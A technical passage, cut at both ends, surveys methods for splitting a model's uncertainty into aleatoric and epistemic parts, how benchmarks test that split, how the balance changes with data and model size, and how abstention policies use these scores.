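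The weakness is that these numbers aren't real counts. The network learns them from ordinary labels, which don't show how large the numbers should be for each input. Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that minimising a loss on such labels does not push the network towards second-order distributions that represent its epistemic uncertainty accurately.

Evidential networks have had mixed results at best in practice. In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, they did worse than a single ordinary network at choosing which images to leave unanswered, and they were among the worst at spotting unfamiliar ones. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025) compared 13 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* and found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.4 for evidential networks and below 0.04 for almost all the others. Mucsányi,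 Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that evidential networks were unusually good at predicting their own errors on photographs, but they were also less accurate, and the advantage disappeared at similar levels of accuracy.

### Distance from the training data

A classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called features. After training, developers can fit a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and measure how far a new input lies from these distributions. This distance is the epistemic estimate, and the entropy of the network's ordinary class probabilities can serve as the aleatoric one. The method takes one network and one run, plus the fitting step. The two estimates have different units, so they can't be added into a total, and a policy needs a separate threshold for each.

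The method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input much the same features as a familiar one. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on distorted photographs, and the best detector used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out a cluster is in each direction. However, it was the only method trained specifically to detect distortions of that severity, and its advantage vanished at the next level of severity. A closely related method came last, scoring 0.675 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

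### Certain heads or certain tails

Researchers also disagree about what an epistemic estimate should measure. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or never does. Each possibility fully determines the outcome, so mutual information classifies all 0.693 nats of uncertainty as epistemic, the highest possible value for two outcomes. For an untested coin that could have any bias, the epistemic part is only 0.193 nats.

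Wimmer and colleagues think this is backwards. Their axioms require epistemic uncertainty to be highest when every bias is equally plausible, because a learner who has ruled out all but two candidates knows more than one who has ruled out nothing. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. According to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), the same axioms imply that the all-or-nothing coin has almost no epistemic uncertainty. The post also describes a third school, which defines epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data. That definition gives no rating for this coin unless we know what data the learner had seen.

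Which measure is better can depend on the decision. In the two-toss game described earlier, trying an unknown coin first gains 0.25 points if the coin is all-or-nothing and 0.083 if it could have any bias, because one toss of the all-or-nothing coin fully reveals its bias. Disagreement is therefore the better guide to which coin to try. Counting the remaining candidates would favour the coin with the smaller gain, although it might suit someone who wants to know how far an investigation has progressed.

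Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without becoming wider. It is 0.027 nats if a coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.047 nats if the range is 0.6 to 1. The variance is 0.013 in both cases. *Label-Wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* proposes variance-based measures for each class, partly to avoid such problems. However, the variance is three times as high for the all-or-nothing coin as for the untested one, so using it does not resolve the main dispute.

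Definitions can differ even within one benchmark. For ensembles, Baur and colleagues define total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction. For evidential networks, they treat this entropy as the aleatoric part and define a larger total in their appendix. Under the evidential formulas, the untested coin has 0.693 nats of aleatoric and 0.307 of epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.5 and 0.193 under the ensemble formulas. A threshold set for one method may therefore be wrong for another.

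### Testing the separation

Mucsányi and colleagues ran the first benchmark of whether the two estimates measure different things. They calculated the rank correlation between the estimates, which is 1 when both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce both estimates.

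The standard formula for the epistemic part also gave disappointing results. A shallow ensemble, whose members share most of one network, was the best of these methods at detecting distorted photographs when the researchers could choose among fourteen ways of turning its output into a score. With the standard epistemic formula, it did no better than the single-score baseline, an ordinary network, even though its extra members gave it an advantage.

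Even perfect estimates might be correlated, because ambiguous images may also be rare in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. A theorem cited in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) supports the stronger claim that valid estimates must be highly correlated when noise and difficulty occur together in the data. A better test of separation is therefore whether each estimate responds to the wrong kind of uncertainty. This test needs data in which noise and ignorance vary independently, because otherwise even a perfect epistemic estimate would appear to respond to noise.

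The reply has some merit, because the 0.45 figure relies on imperfect proxies for both kinds of uncertainty, and errors in these tend to lower a correlation. But it doesn't help a policy designer much, since a second valid estimate adds little if it ranks inputs in nearly the same order as the first, whatever the reason.

In other fields, the correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates varies. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), it reached 0.91 for one model. Baur and colleagues found weaker correlations on chest X-rays, mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 when the models had to detect distorted images, and a few were negative. Yet less correlated estimates did not always work as intended. With one of the two network designs, the epistemic estimate was better than the aleatoric one at detecting distorted X-rays for only three methods, two of them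 ensembles. Baur and colleagues did not include total uncertainty in this comparison, so it has no single-score baseline.

Christensen and colleagues studied networks that outline structures in medical images. They paired four ways of estimating aleatoric uncertainty with five options for the epistemic part, and tested the 19 valid combinations on lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the eye. In theory, epistemic uncertainty should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, aleatoric uncertainty at predicting where experts disagree, and total uncertainty at calibration. To check this, they computed

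Δ = (arctan(c/i) − π/4) / (π/4)

where c is the score of the estimate that theory favours and i is the score of its rival. If the epistemic estimate scores 0.9 at detecting unfamiliar images and the aleatoric estimate scores 0.6, Δ is 0.25. If they score the same, Δ is zero. For calibration error, where lower is better, the sign is reversed.

The estimate that theory favours performed best for most combinations, and ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. An ensemble of five ordinary networks was the best choice overall. These results are more encouraging than the ImageNet result, although Δ measures usefulness for a task and does not directly measure whether the two estimates are independent.

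Epistemic estimates were also very small, averaging less than a fifth of the aleatoric estimate in every combination with a genuine epistemic component. The total was therefore mostly aleatoric. The test for unfamiliar images did not include a single total score, but the aleatoric estimate is a reasonable stand-in for one. The ensembles' success on that test therefore suggests that the epistemic estimate contains useful information that is largely lost in the total.

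All these tests evaluate the estimates indirectly, by how well they perform a task or match human disagreement. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) compare the estimates directly with a known ground truth, but they first have to choose among competing definitions.

### When an ensemble's disagreement misleads

Ensembles do best in the medical tests, but their disagreement can be a poor measure of ignorance. Young (2026) proves two results about this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*.

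The first proof concerns training that leads every network to the same best prediction. Suppose the true probability of an outcome is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the training data cannot show which. Half the networks in an ideal ensemble would predict 0.1 and half 0.9, giving an epistemic part of 0.368 nats. But the single prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.5, so sufficient training pushes every network towards it and the disagreement disappears. When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem of this kind, their epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.368. The proof applies most directly to networks trained across many datasets to make predictions from whatever data they receive.

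The second result concerns models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data perfectly, and where training ends depends on where it began. For linear models trained by gradient descent, Young shows that the variance of an ensemble's predictions at an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights, and Px is the part of the input about which the training data contain no information. Doubling α quadruples the epistemic estimate even though the data are unchanged. If plausible values of the true weights have a spread of τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖², so the ensemble's estimate is (α/τ)² times the correct value.

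This factor is the same for every input. In Young's linear case, an ensemble therefore still ranks inputs correctly by epistemic uncertainty, and a policy that sends the top 5% to a person would choose the right inputs. A policy that adds the epistemic estimate to the aleatoric one, or compares it with a fixed limit, could make serious errors. The problem is worse if disagreement within the ensemble disappears, because there may then be no useful ranking. Real ensembles fall between these two cases.

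### Separating the estimates by design

Another approach takes the two estimates from different sources. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the Mahalanobis distance with an ordinary network's uncertainty score and found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between them. *HybridFlow* (2025), a model for numerical predictions, also had a lower correlation between its estimates than ordinary networks that output a variance on most of the datasets tested. Low correlation alone doesn't show that the estimates measure the right things, since a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* also notes that two signals with a low rank correlation can still depend on the same hidden factor in more complicated ways.

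Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, designed CREDENCE, a text classifier that estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. It first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses these to predict the overall rating. Five small add-on networks predict each concept from the same encoded text. Their lowest and highest probabilities bound an interval, known as a credal set, and the variance of the five probabilities is the epistemic estimate. A separate output, trained on disagreement among human annotators, provides the aleatoric estimate.

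On restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators marked a concept as unknown, compared with 0.356 for the best rival method. Most of this gain came from training on annotator labels. The correlation was at most 0.523 when the separate aleatoric output was trained without those labels, and 0.356 when that output was removed. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.287 with the model's errors, compared with 0.189 for a similar ensemble. The main comparison left out the fair baseline, a confidence score from the same five add-on networks.

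Mukherjee and colleagues also used the estimates to choose which concepts to correct by replacing them with their true values. On film reviews, correcting the five concepts with the highest aleatoric estimates raised accuracy by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the five with the highest epistemic estimates. The two estimates selected different concepts, but the researchers did not test ranking concepts by a single combined score. The film reviews had no labels for human disagreement, so it is unclear what the aleatoric estimate measured.

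### What a policy inherits

A policy that uses both estimates can act differently from one that uses a single score only when one estimate is high and the other is low. Suppose a policy labels each estimate high or low relative to its median and chooses among four actions, one for each combination. If the estimates have a perfect rank correlation, two of the four actions never occur. The table shows how often one estimate is high and the other low, assuming they follow a joint bell-shaped distribution after suitable rescaling.

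| Rank correlation | Where this value comes from | One high, one low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated estimates | 50% |
| 0.15 | Mahalanobis distance and an ordinary network | 45% |
| 0.45 | Highest estimate of unavoidable correlation on ImageNet | 35% |
| 0.78 | Lowest value for a standard split on ImageNet | 21% |
| 0.99 | Highest value for a standard split on ImageNet | 4% |

At a correlation of 0.99, most of the remaining 4% also lie close to both medians, where a small estimation error can change the action. The four-action policy therefore behaves almost like a single-threshold policy, despite being more complex.

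Separate estimates may also misidentify why a model is uncertain. Baur and colleagues suggest that high aleatoric uncertainty about an X-ray could prompt staff to take the image again, while high epistemic uncertainty calls for expert review. If the aleatoric estimate also rises when an X-ray shows a disease unfamiliar to the model, staff may repeat a good X-ray and get another image that the model can't interpret. A single confidence score would flag the case without suggesting a cause.

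## Which kind of uncertainty dominates with little data, much data and unfamiliar inputs

The balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how much training data the model has, how ambiguous the labels are and how closely new inputs resemble the training data. Linear regression is a good first example because statisticians can calculate its uncertainty exactly.

### How the mix changes with data

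A linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, as a weighted sum of d features. Suppose a developer fits the d weights by least squares to n examples whose outcomes contain independent noise of variance s. If the matrix X has one row of features per example and y lists the observed outcomes, the fitted values are Hy, where

H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Because the weights come from noisy outcomes, each fitted value has an error of its own. For example i, the variance of this error is s times the i-th diagonal entry of H. The diagonal entries of H always add up to d, so the average epistemic variance over the training inputs is s·d/n. A new outcome at one of these inputs also has its own noise, with variance s. The epistemic share of the total is therefore

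(s·d/n) / (s + s·d/n) = d/(n + d)

For a model with 10 weights, epistemic uncertainty makes up 50% of the predictive variance after 10 examples, 20% after 40 and 1% after 1,000. This share does not depend on the noise variance, because noisier outcomes also make the weights harder to learn.

The formula assumes the true relationship is linear in the chosen features, the noise is equally large everywhere and the model will be used on inputs like those it was trained on. Even fresh inputs from the same bell-shaped distribution raise the average epistemic variance to s·d/(n − d − 1), which makes the epistemic share 26% instead of 20% after 40 examples. The formula also assumes the developer has no prior information about the weights. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for uncorrelated features in which each weight has a prior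 variance v. The epistemic variance is then d/(1/v + n/s), which equals d·v before any data arrive and approaches s·d/n as they accumulate.

Neural networks often violate these assumptions. For instance, developers usually penalise large weights during training, and Jiménez and colleagues show that the resulting bias can substantially distort uncertainty estimates even when the network could represent the true function. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that more data only lead a model to the best predictor of its type, so if every predictor of that type is wrong, some ignorance remains however much data there is.

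A similar law holds for classification. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that mutual information falls in proportion to 1/n when the model is correct and the data determine its parameters. With two classes, it is approximately

Var(predicted probability) / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the true probability. For a coin tossed n times, the variance of the estimated bias is about p(1 − p)/n, so the epistemic part is about 1/(2n) whatever the bias. For the coin with 198 recorded tosses this gives 0.0025 nats, the same as the exact calculation.

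### From few examples to many

With few examples, epistemic uncertainty is large and varies widely between inputs. The table shows epistemic uncertainty's share of the total variance for a straight line fitted to examples spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Input | Share with 20 examples | Share with 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre of the data) | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1 (edge of the data) | 16% | 0.2% |
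| 3 | 56% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 93% | 13% |

A developer who fits one line and reports only the noise variance gives every input the same score and is overconfident about all of them, especially the distant ones. The total variance ranks the inputs correctly, and splitting it would not change the order, because the noise is the same everywhere and only adds a constant to the epistemic part.

With many examples and ambiguous labels, aleatoric uncertainty dominates. It can still vary between inputs, because some cases are more ambiguous than others. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to separate two overlapping crescents of points, using between 100 and a million examples. As the number of examples grew, the epistemic estimate kept shrinking, while the aleatoric estimate levelled off and made up almost all of the total. In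 this setting, a well-calibrated confidence score is close to ideal for deciding which predictions to trust.

Whether a label is ambiguous depends on what the model can observe. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. The second measurement removes aleatoric uncertainty but gives the model more to learn. In the regression formula, going from 10 features to 20 with 1,000 examples raises the epistemic share from 1% to 2%.

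If there are many examples and the labels are clean, almost all the remaining errors come from ignorance, mostly about unusual cases. The standard entropy measure can still classify most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. Suppose a coin has landed heads on all 198 tosses. A forecaster who initially considered every bias equally likely now gives heads a probability of 0.995. The total entropy is 0.031 nats, of which only 0.002, or 7%, counts as epistemic. If the coin has two heads, the true share is 100%. The rest counts as aleatoric because the biases that remain plausible are mostly just below 1.

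A confidence score usually works well with clean labels, since there is little noise to confuse with ignorance, but it can still be high for wrong answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs from a standard test set that an image classifier mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%. These two errors do not prove that the scores are badly calibrated, because a calibrated classifier is wrong on 17% of the images it labels with 83% confidence.

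### Rare subgroups

A large dataset can contain groups with very little data. Suppose a model fits 10 separate weights for each of two groups of patients. The common group has 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1.25, while the rare group has 40 examples and a noise variance of 1. The total variance is about 1.25 for both. In the rare group, a fifth of this is epistemic, and another 40 examples would lower the total to 1.125. In the common group, another 40 examples would barely change the total. A developer deciding which group to study next therefore needs an accurate epistemic estimate, because the total is nearly the same for both groups.

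A model can also be poorly calibrated for a rare group without much effect on its average calibration. If a group makes up 1% of cases and the model's confidence for that group is 20 percentage points too high, the error adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

In *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024) divided records of weekly industrial gas deliveries into three groups by how variable the demand was. To make one group rare, they removed 98% of the training data for the middle group. Errors for that group increased, but the aleatoric estimate hardly changed. An indicator of epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric uncertainty rose for random forests, dropout and ensembles, as it should, but not significantly for evidential networks. All the methods had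 difficulty when the missing data came from the least variable group.

The experiment had no single-score baseline. Total uncertainty would also have risen, since the aleatoric part stayed about the same, so the gap might have been detected from the total alone. Separate estimates would be more useful for distinguishing the depleted group from one whose demand is naturally erratic.

### Unfamiliar inputs

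Under distribution shift, epistemic uncertainty ought to dominate, as it does for the line fitted to 20 examples. But with 2,000 examples, the line's epistemic share at an input of 3 is only 1.4%. That is reasonable if the true relationship is a straight line. If the outcome is instead the square of the input plus noise of variance 0.1, the best line for inputs between −1 and 1 is flat at about 0.33, and the developer would mistake the curve for a little extra noise. At an input of 3, the line predicts 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.44, while the true average is 9. The prediction is wrong by about 20 standard deviations, and the error can't be detected from either the total uncertainty or its split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

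Classifiers can become more confident as inputs become less familiar. For example, two models might give a class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), one with w = 1 and the other with w = 2. At x = 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.88. At x = 10, both exceed 0.9999. If the training data all lay between −1 and 1, the pattern is untested at x = 10, yet both models are highly confident there and barely disagree. An epistemic estimate can flag unfamiliar inputs only if the candidate models make different predictions outside the training data.

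Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared familiar and unfamiliar inputs on which the individual networks were about equally uncertain. The networks disagreed no more on the unfamiliar inputs, although they should have if disagreement measured ignorance. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution about using ensembles to separate the sources of uncertainty. Their result also suggests that when a policy has to spot unfamiliar inputs, ensemble disagreement may add little information beyond the individual networks' uncertainty.

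### When one score is enough

A policy that sends the most doubtful 5% of cases to a person uses only the order of the scores, so a single score is sufficient if it ranks inputs in the same order as the ideal score for the decision. The ideal score for accepting or rejecting answers is the expected loss, which total uncertainty measures if it is defined for the same loss. The ideal score for choosing examples to label is the expected benefit of the label, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty.

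Suppose the ideal score is the epistemic part, E, but the policy receives only the total, A + E. Ranking by the total gives the same order as ranking by E if the aleatoric part, A, is negligible, is constant, or rises whenever E rises. The last case occurs in the regression formula when every group has the same number of examples. A group with noisier outcomes then also has a larger epistemic variance, s·d/n, so A, E and the total all give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when groups differ in both noise and sample size, as the two groups of patients do.

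If A and E vary independently, the correlation between the total and the epistemic part is

SD(E) / √(SD(A)² + SD(E)²)

where SD is the standard deviation across inputs. The correlation is 0.995 if E varies ten times as much as A, 0.71 if they vary equally and 0.10 if A varies ten times as much as E. The average size of each part does not matter, so a large but constant amount of noise is harmless.

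According to this formula, the total is least useful for finding ignorance when data is plentiful and some labels are more ambiguous than others. This usually matters little, because little ignorance remains. Rare subgroups are the important exception, since a few inputs can have a large epistemic part while noise determines the ranking of all the others.

Ranking inputs by uncertainty is not enough for every policy. A policy that compares uncertainty with an expense, such as the cost of another laboratory test, also needs the size of the score to be accurate. A policy with several actions may need more than one ranking, for example to separate ambiguous faces from unfamiliar ones.

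### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

Many textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that disappears with more data. Young proves that this definition conflicts with the standard measure, using an example with two regions. In region 0, every label is a fair coin toss. In region 1, every label equals a single hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from region 0, and the model must predict a label in region 1.

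In a medical version, half of all adults might respond to a drug, apparently at random, while either all children respond or none do, with equal probability. A trial that enrols only adults provides no information about children, whether it has a hundred participants or a million. The uncertainty about a child's response stays at one bit, or 0.693 nats. The mutual information is also one bit, so all of this uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, and treating a single child would remove it.

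By the textbook definition, the doubt is neither epistemic, because more training data never reduce it, nor aleatoric, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it entirely. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds according to what would remove it.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example from the drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing | Whether a particular adult will respond |
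| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The adult response rate early in the trial |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Whether children respond |

Accurate separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty distinguish the adult from the child, which a single confidence score does not. But a policy that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data could still enrol another thousand adults rather than children, and checking the model's calibration on those adults would not reveal the mistake.

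The problem is almost as serious when the second region is rare instead of absent. Suppose one patient in 10,000 is a child. The expected ignorance left after n patients is the original amount multiplied by (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, the chance that no child has enrolled yet. About 61% remains after 5,000 patients and 37% after 10,000. Observations from the right region reduce ignorance much faster, even if their labels are noisy. If each label in region 1 is wrong 10% of the time, then by Young's bound, ten observations there reduce ignorance from 0.368 nats to at most 0.006.

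More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young describes a hidden bit and an unrelated outcome, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a sensor that reports only whether they match. Before the reading, knowing the hidden bit would not help predict the outcome, so the one bit of uncertainty about the outcome is all aleatoric. After the reading, the hidden bit determines the outcome, so the uncertainty is still one bit but is now all epistemic.

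One objection is that "reducible" has always meant reducible by some data or other. Young replies that the definition then depends on which data someone can collect, which is the point of the three-way split. He also argues that common practice follows the literal definition, for example when researchers validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. His argument is strongest against systems that can only draw more examples from the same source. A developer who can choose where to sample has less of this problem, but still has to find out which source would settle the question.

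*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) describes uncertainty about a network's weights that may remain even when unlimited data has removed uncertainty about its predictions. This can happen because different weights can produce exactly the same predictions. A policy that acts only on predictions can ignore this remaining uncertainty.

### Estimates as datasets and models grow

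The regression formula predicts that epistemic uncertainty falls with more data and rises with more parameters. Measurements on neural networks support the first prediction much better than the second.

Rosso and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates for image classifiers usually followed a power law in the number of training examples, on both ordinary and corrupted images. The exponents depended on the network and the training method, and under one training method the epistemic estimate rose with more data. Aleatoric estimates often fell as the training set grew. True aleatoric uncertainty would stay the same because the test images did not change, so the fall suggests that these estimates included some epistemic uncertainty.

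Fellaji and colleagues tested both predictions with ensembles of ten small networks. When they moved to the next larger training set, the epistemic estimate fell every time on handwritten digits and 88% of the time on photographs of house numbers, but only 42% of the time on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects. The estimate should also have fallen when they moved to the next smaller network, but it never did on digits, and it did in only 17% and 15% of comparisons on the other two datasets. Larger networks usually had smaller epistemic estimates, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Fellaji and colleagues blame poor approximations of the belief about the weights, not the measure itself.

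Kirsch (2024) offers a possible explanation in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*. The averaged predictions of several ensembles differ less as each ensemble grows, because averaging removes the variation between members. Kirsch suggests that a wide network similarly averages over many internal parts. In support, he extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network and recovered most of the disagreement of a separately trained ensemble, though he acknowledges that this does not prove the explanation.

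Other results are less uniform. Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic estimates fell slowly with size in one family of image models, while in another they rose or stayed roughly flat depending on the estimation method. For language models, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found a slow decline in disagreement, which they measured as the improvement in loss when an ensemble's predictions are combined. Disagreement was proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger would have 17% to 37% less of it. Disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas. In the smaller models the team trained itself, more data made little difference after an early phase.

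Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this disagreement among ensemble members the visible part of epistemic uncertainty, and the errors that all members share the invisible part. They estimate that the invisible part shrinks faster as models grow, so disagreement would capture a larger share of epistemic uncertainty even as it declines. The size of that increase is uncertain because calculating it requires an estimate of the loss that a perfect model would still incur.

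They also compared disagreement with a single score, the entropy of one model's prediction. For the larger public models, disagreement better identified the passages where predictions differed most from those of a reference model. The comparison was not entirely fair because the entropy came from one model instead of the ensemble's combined prediction.

Developers who adapt an existing language model may see much less disagreement between models. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned one on increasing amounts of data, its uncertainty estimates stayed flat, which they attribute to its extensive earlier training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that ensemble members that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models do. A low epistemic estimate for a fine-tuned model may therefore reflect a shared starting point more than knowledge.

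Epistemic estimates can shrink without ranking inputs any worse. In Kirsch's experiments with handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but became slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing, which were absent from their training data. On the same task, Fellaji and colleagues trained each network in an ensemble to favour a different class slightly. This raised the average epistemic estimate from 0.014 to 0.245 nats, but detection fell from 0.88 to 0.86 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the same change multiplied the estimate by five and improved detection from 0.69 to 0.74. A policy with a fixed epistemic threshold could therefore hand over far fewer cases after an upgrade to a larger model, even if the new model ranks them just as well.

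## Deciding whether to answer or abstain

Many predictive systems can decline to answer, which researchers call selective prediction or prediction with a reject option. An image classifier might leave a blurred photograph unlabelled, and a diagnostic model might return no result for an unusual patient. A policy for abstaining needs a score that ranks inputs by how strongly the system should avoid answering them. Whether total or epistemic uncertainty is the better score depends on whether the aim is low risk or low regret.

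The risk of an answer is its expected loss, T. A predictor that knew the true process would still have an expected loss of A because of noise. The difference, E = T − A, is the regret.

Three numbers describe how a policy performs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, selective risk is the average risk of those answers, and selective regret is their average regret. Let C(x) be 1 if the policy answers input x and 0 if it abstains. Over n inputs,

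coverage = Σ C(x) / n

selective risk = Σ C(x) T(x) / Σ C(x)

selective regret = Σ C(x) E(x) / Σ C(x)

Suppose half of a model's inputs are noisy, with aleatoric uncertainty A = 0.40 and epistemic uncertainty E = 0.02, and half are unfamiliar, with A = 0.10 and E = 0.20.

| Inputs the policy answers | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Only the unfamiliar ones | 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
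| Only the noisy ones | 50% | 0.42 | 0.02 |

Rejecting the noisy inputs lowers the risk but raises the regret, and rejecting the unfamiliar inputs does the opposite.

### Low risk and total uncertainty

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for a system that incurs a fixed loss ε whenever it abstains. The system should answer when T, the expected loss from answering, is at most ε, and abstain otherwise. If ε is 0.35, it should answer the unfamiliar inputs, where T is 0.30, and abstain on the noisy ones, where T is 0.42. This policy doesn't require an estimate of how much of T is epistemic.

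Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, so all the risk is aleatoric. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) describe the same rule for a model trained on limited data. T is now the expected loss under the model's predictive distribution, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

When an answer is simply right or wrong, T is one minus the top-class probability. If a mistake incurs a loss of 1 and abstaining a loss of 0.2, the system should answer when the top-class probability is at least 0.8. This policy requires only a calibrated confidence score. Abstaining is just another action with a known loss, so by the earlier result about one-off decisions, the predictive distribution is enough to decide when to choose it.

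Some policies have a required coverage instead of a penalty for abstaining. A clinic might need its software to read 90% of scans. Total uncertainty is still the right score, and the best policy rejects the 10% of scans where it is highest. If the software read a scan with a higher risk than one it rejected, swapping the two would lower the selective risk without changing the coverage.

### Low regret and epistemic uncertainty

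Franc and Paplham change the objective to penalize the policy only for its regret when it answers, and by a fixed amount δ when it abstains. The average penalty for answering an input is then E, so the policy should answer when E is at most δ. The model's answers stay the same as under Chow's rule, because no answer can change the loss of the perfectly informed predictor, but the rule for withholding them changes.

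The true regret is unknown, so the abstention rule uses the expected regret under the model's posterior. With logarithmic loss this is the mutual information, and with squared error it is the epistemic variance. Suppose a forecaster is asked for the probability that a coin's next toss is heads, and abstains if the expected regret exceeds 0.1 nats. It answers for the coin with 198 recorded tosses, where the expected regret is 0.0025 nats, and abstains for the untested coin, where it is 0.193 nats, whereas Chow's rule treats the two coins alike.

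This result also bears on Wimmer and colleagues' objection to mutual information, which rates a coin that either always or never lands heads as more uncertain than one that could have any bias. For a policy that limits regret under logarithmic loss, this ranking is correct. A perfectly informed forecaster would predict the first coin with certainty, so a forecast of 0.5 falls much further short of the best possible forecast for that coin than for the second. Franc and Paplham suggest that the axioms may not suit this task.

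To test the theory, they fitted cubic curves to simulated data in 3,000 trials, using training sets of different sizes. The noise variance rose from about 1.5 at one end of the typical inputs to about 4.1 at the other. They compared the epistemic score with two single scores. One was total uncertainty from the same model, a fair baseline. The other was the noise variance alone, used with a curve fitted without prior information.

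The epistemic score gave the lowest regret, averaged over all levels of coverage, for every training set size. Total uncertainty did nearly as well with little data, because most of it was epistemic, but its results approached those of the noise variance alone as the data increased. The test strongly favoured the epistemic score, since the model had the correct form, knew the noise level and was judged on regret. The result confirms the theorem but can't show how well a neural network's imperfect estimates would work.

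### Reasons to prefer low regret

Minimising regret can be a reasonable aim, even though a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient when nobody could have known better. Abstaining doesn't remove noise, and sometimes it only withholds the best answer available. A weather service that published no forecast whenever the chance of rain was near 50% would have a better record but be less useful. Its users would be better off with a forecast of 50%, provided the service has good grounds for it.

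The best policy also depends on what happens after the system abstains. Suppose an ideal predictor that knows the true process handles the rejected inputs, and each referral adds 0.05 to the loss. For a noisy input, the expected loss is 0.42 from answering and 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45 from referring, so the model should answer. For an unfamiliar input, the expected loss is 0.30 from answering and 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 from referring, so the model should refer it. In general, the expected loss is A + E from answering and A + δ from referring, where A is the aleatoric part, E is the epistemic part and δ is the loss added by referral. Since A appears in both, the model should refer an input when E is greater than δ. Real experts and larger models fall short of the ideal predictor, so the gain from referral also depends on how accurate they are.

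This is consistent with the proof that someone who maximises expected utility needs only the predictive distribution for a one-off decision, because that proof assumed that the payoff depends only on the action and the outcome. Here, the payoff from abstaining also depends on what a perfectly informed predictor would have answered, and therefore on the unknown process.

A developer may also want to find the inputs for which the training data is insufficient. Total uncertainty can fail to distinguish these from inputs that are hard for any model. A developer can be held responsible for regret, because a better model could have avoided it, but it makes little sense to hold them responsible for noise.

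Low regret is the wrong target when abstaining leads to a safe default with a fixed loss. If a machine can stop at a loss of 0.35, a policy that limits only regret will let it continue on noisy inputs where the expected loss is 0.42. Stopping would have a lower loss, even though the model's epistemic uncertainty on those inputs is low.

### Limits on both

An organisation may want to limit both. A hospital, for instance, might set one limit on the average loss from its software's answers and another on the part that a better model would have avoided. A theorem by Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, gives the policy with the highest coverage within both limits. It answers an input when

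(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

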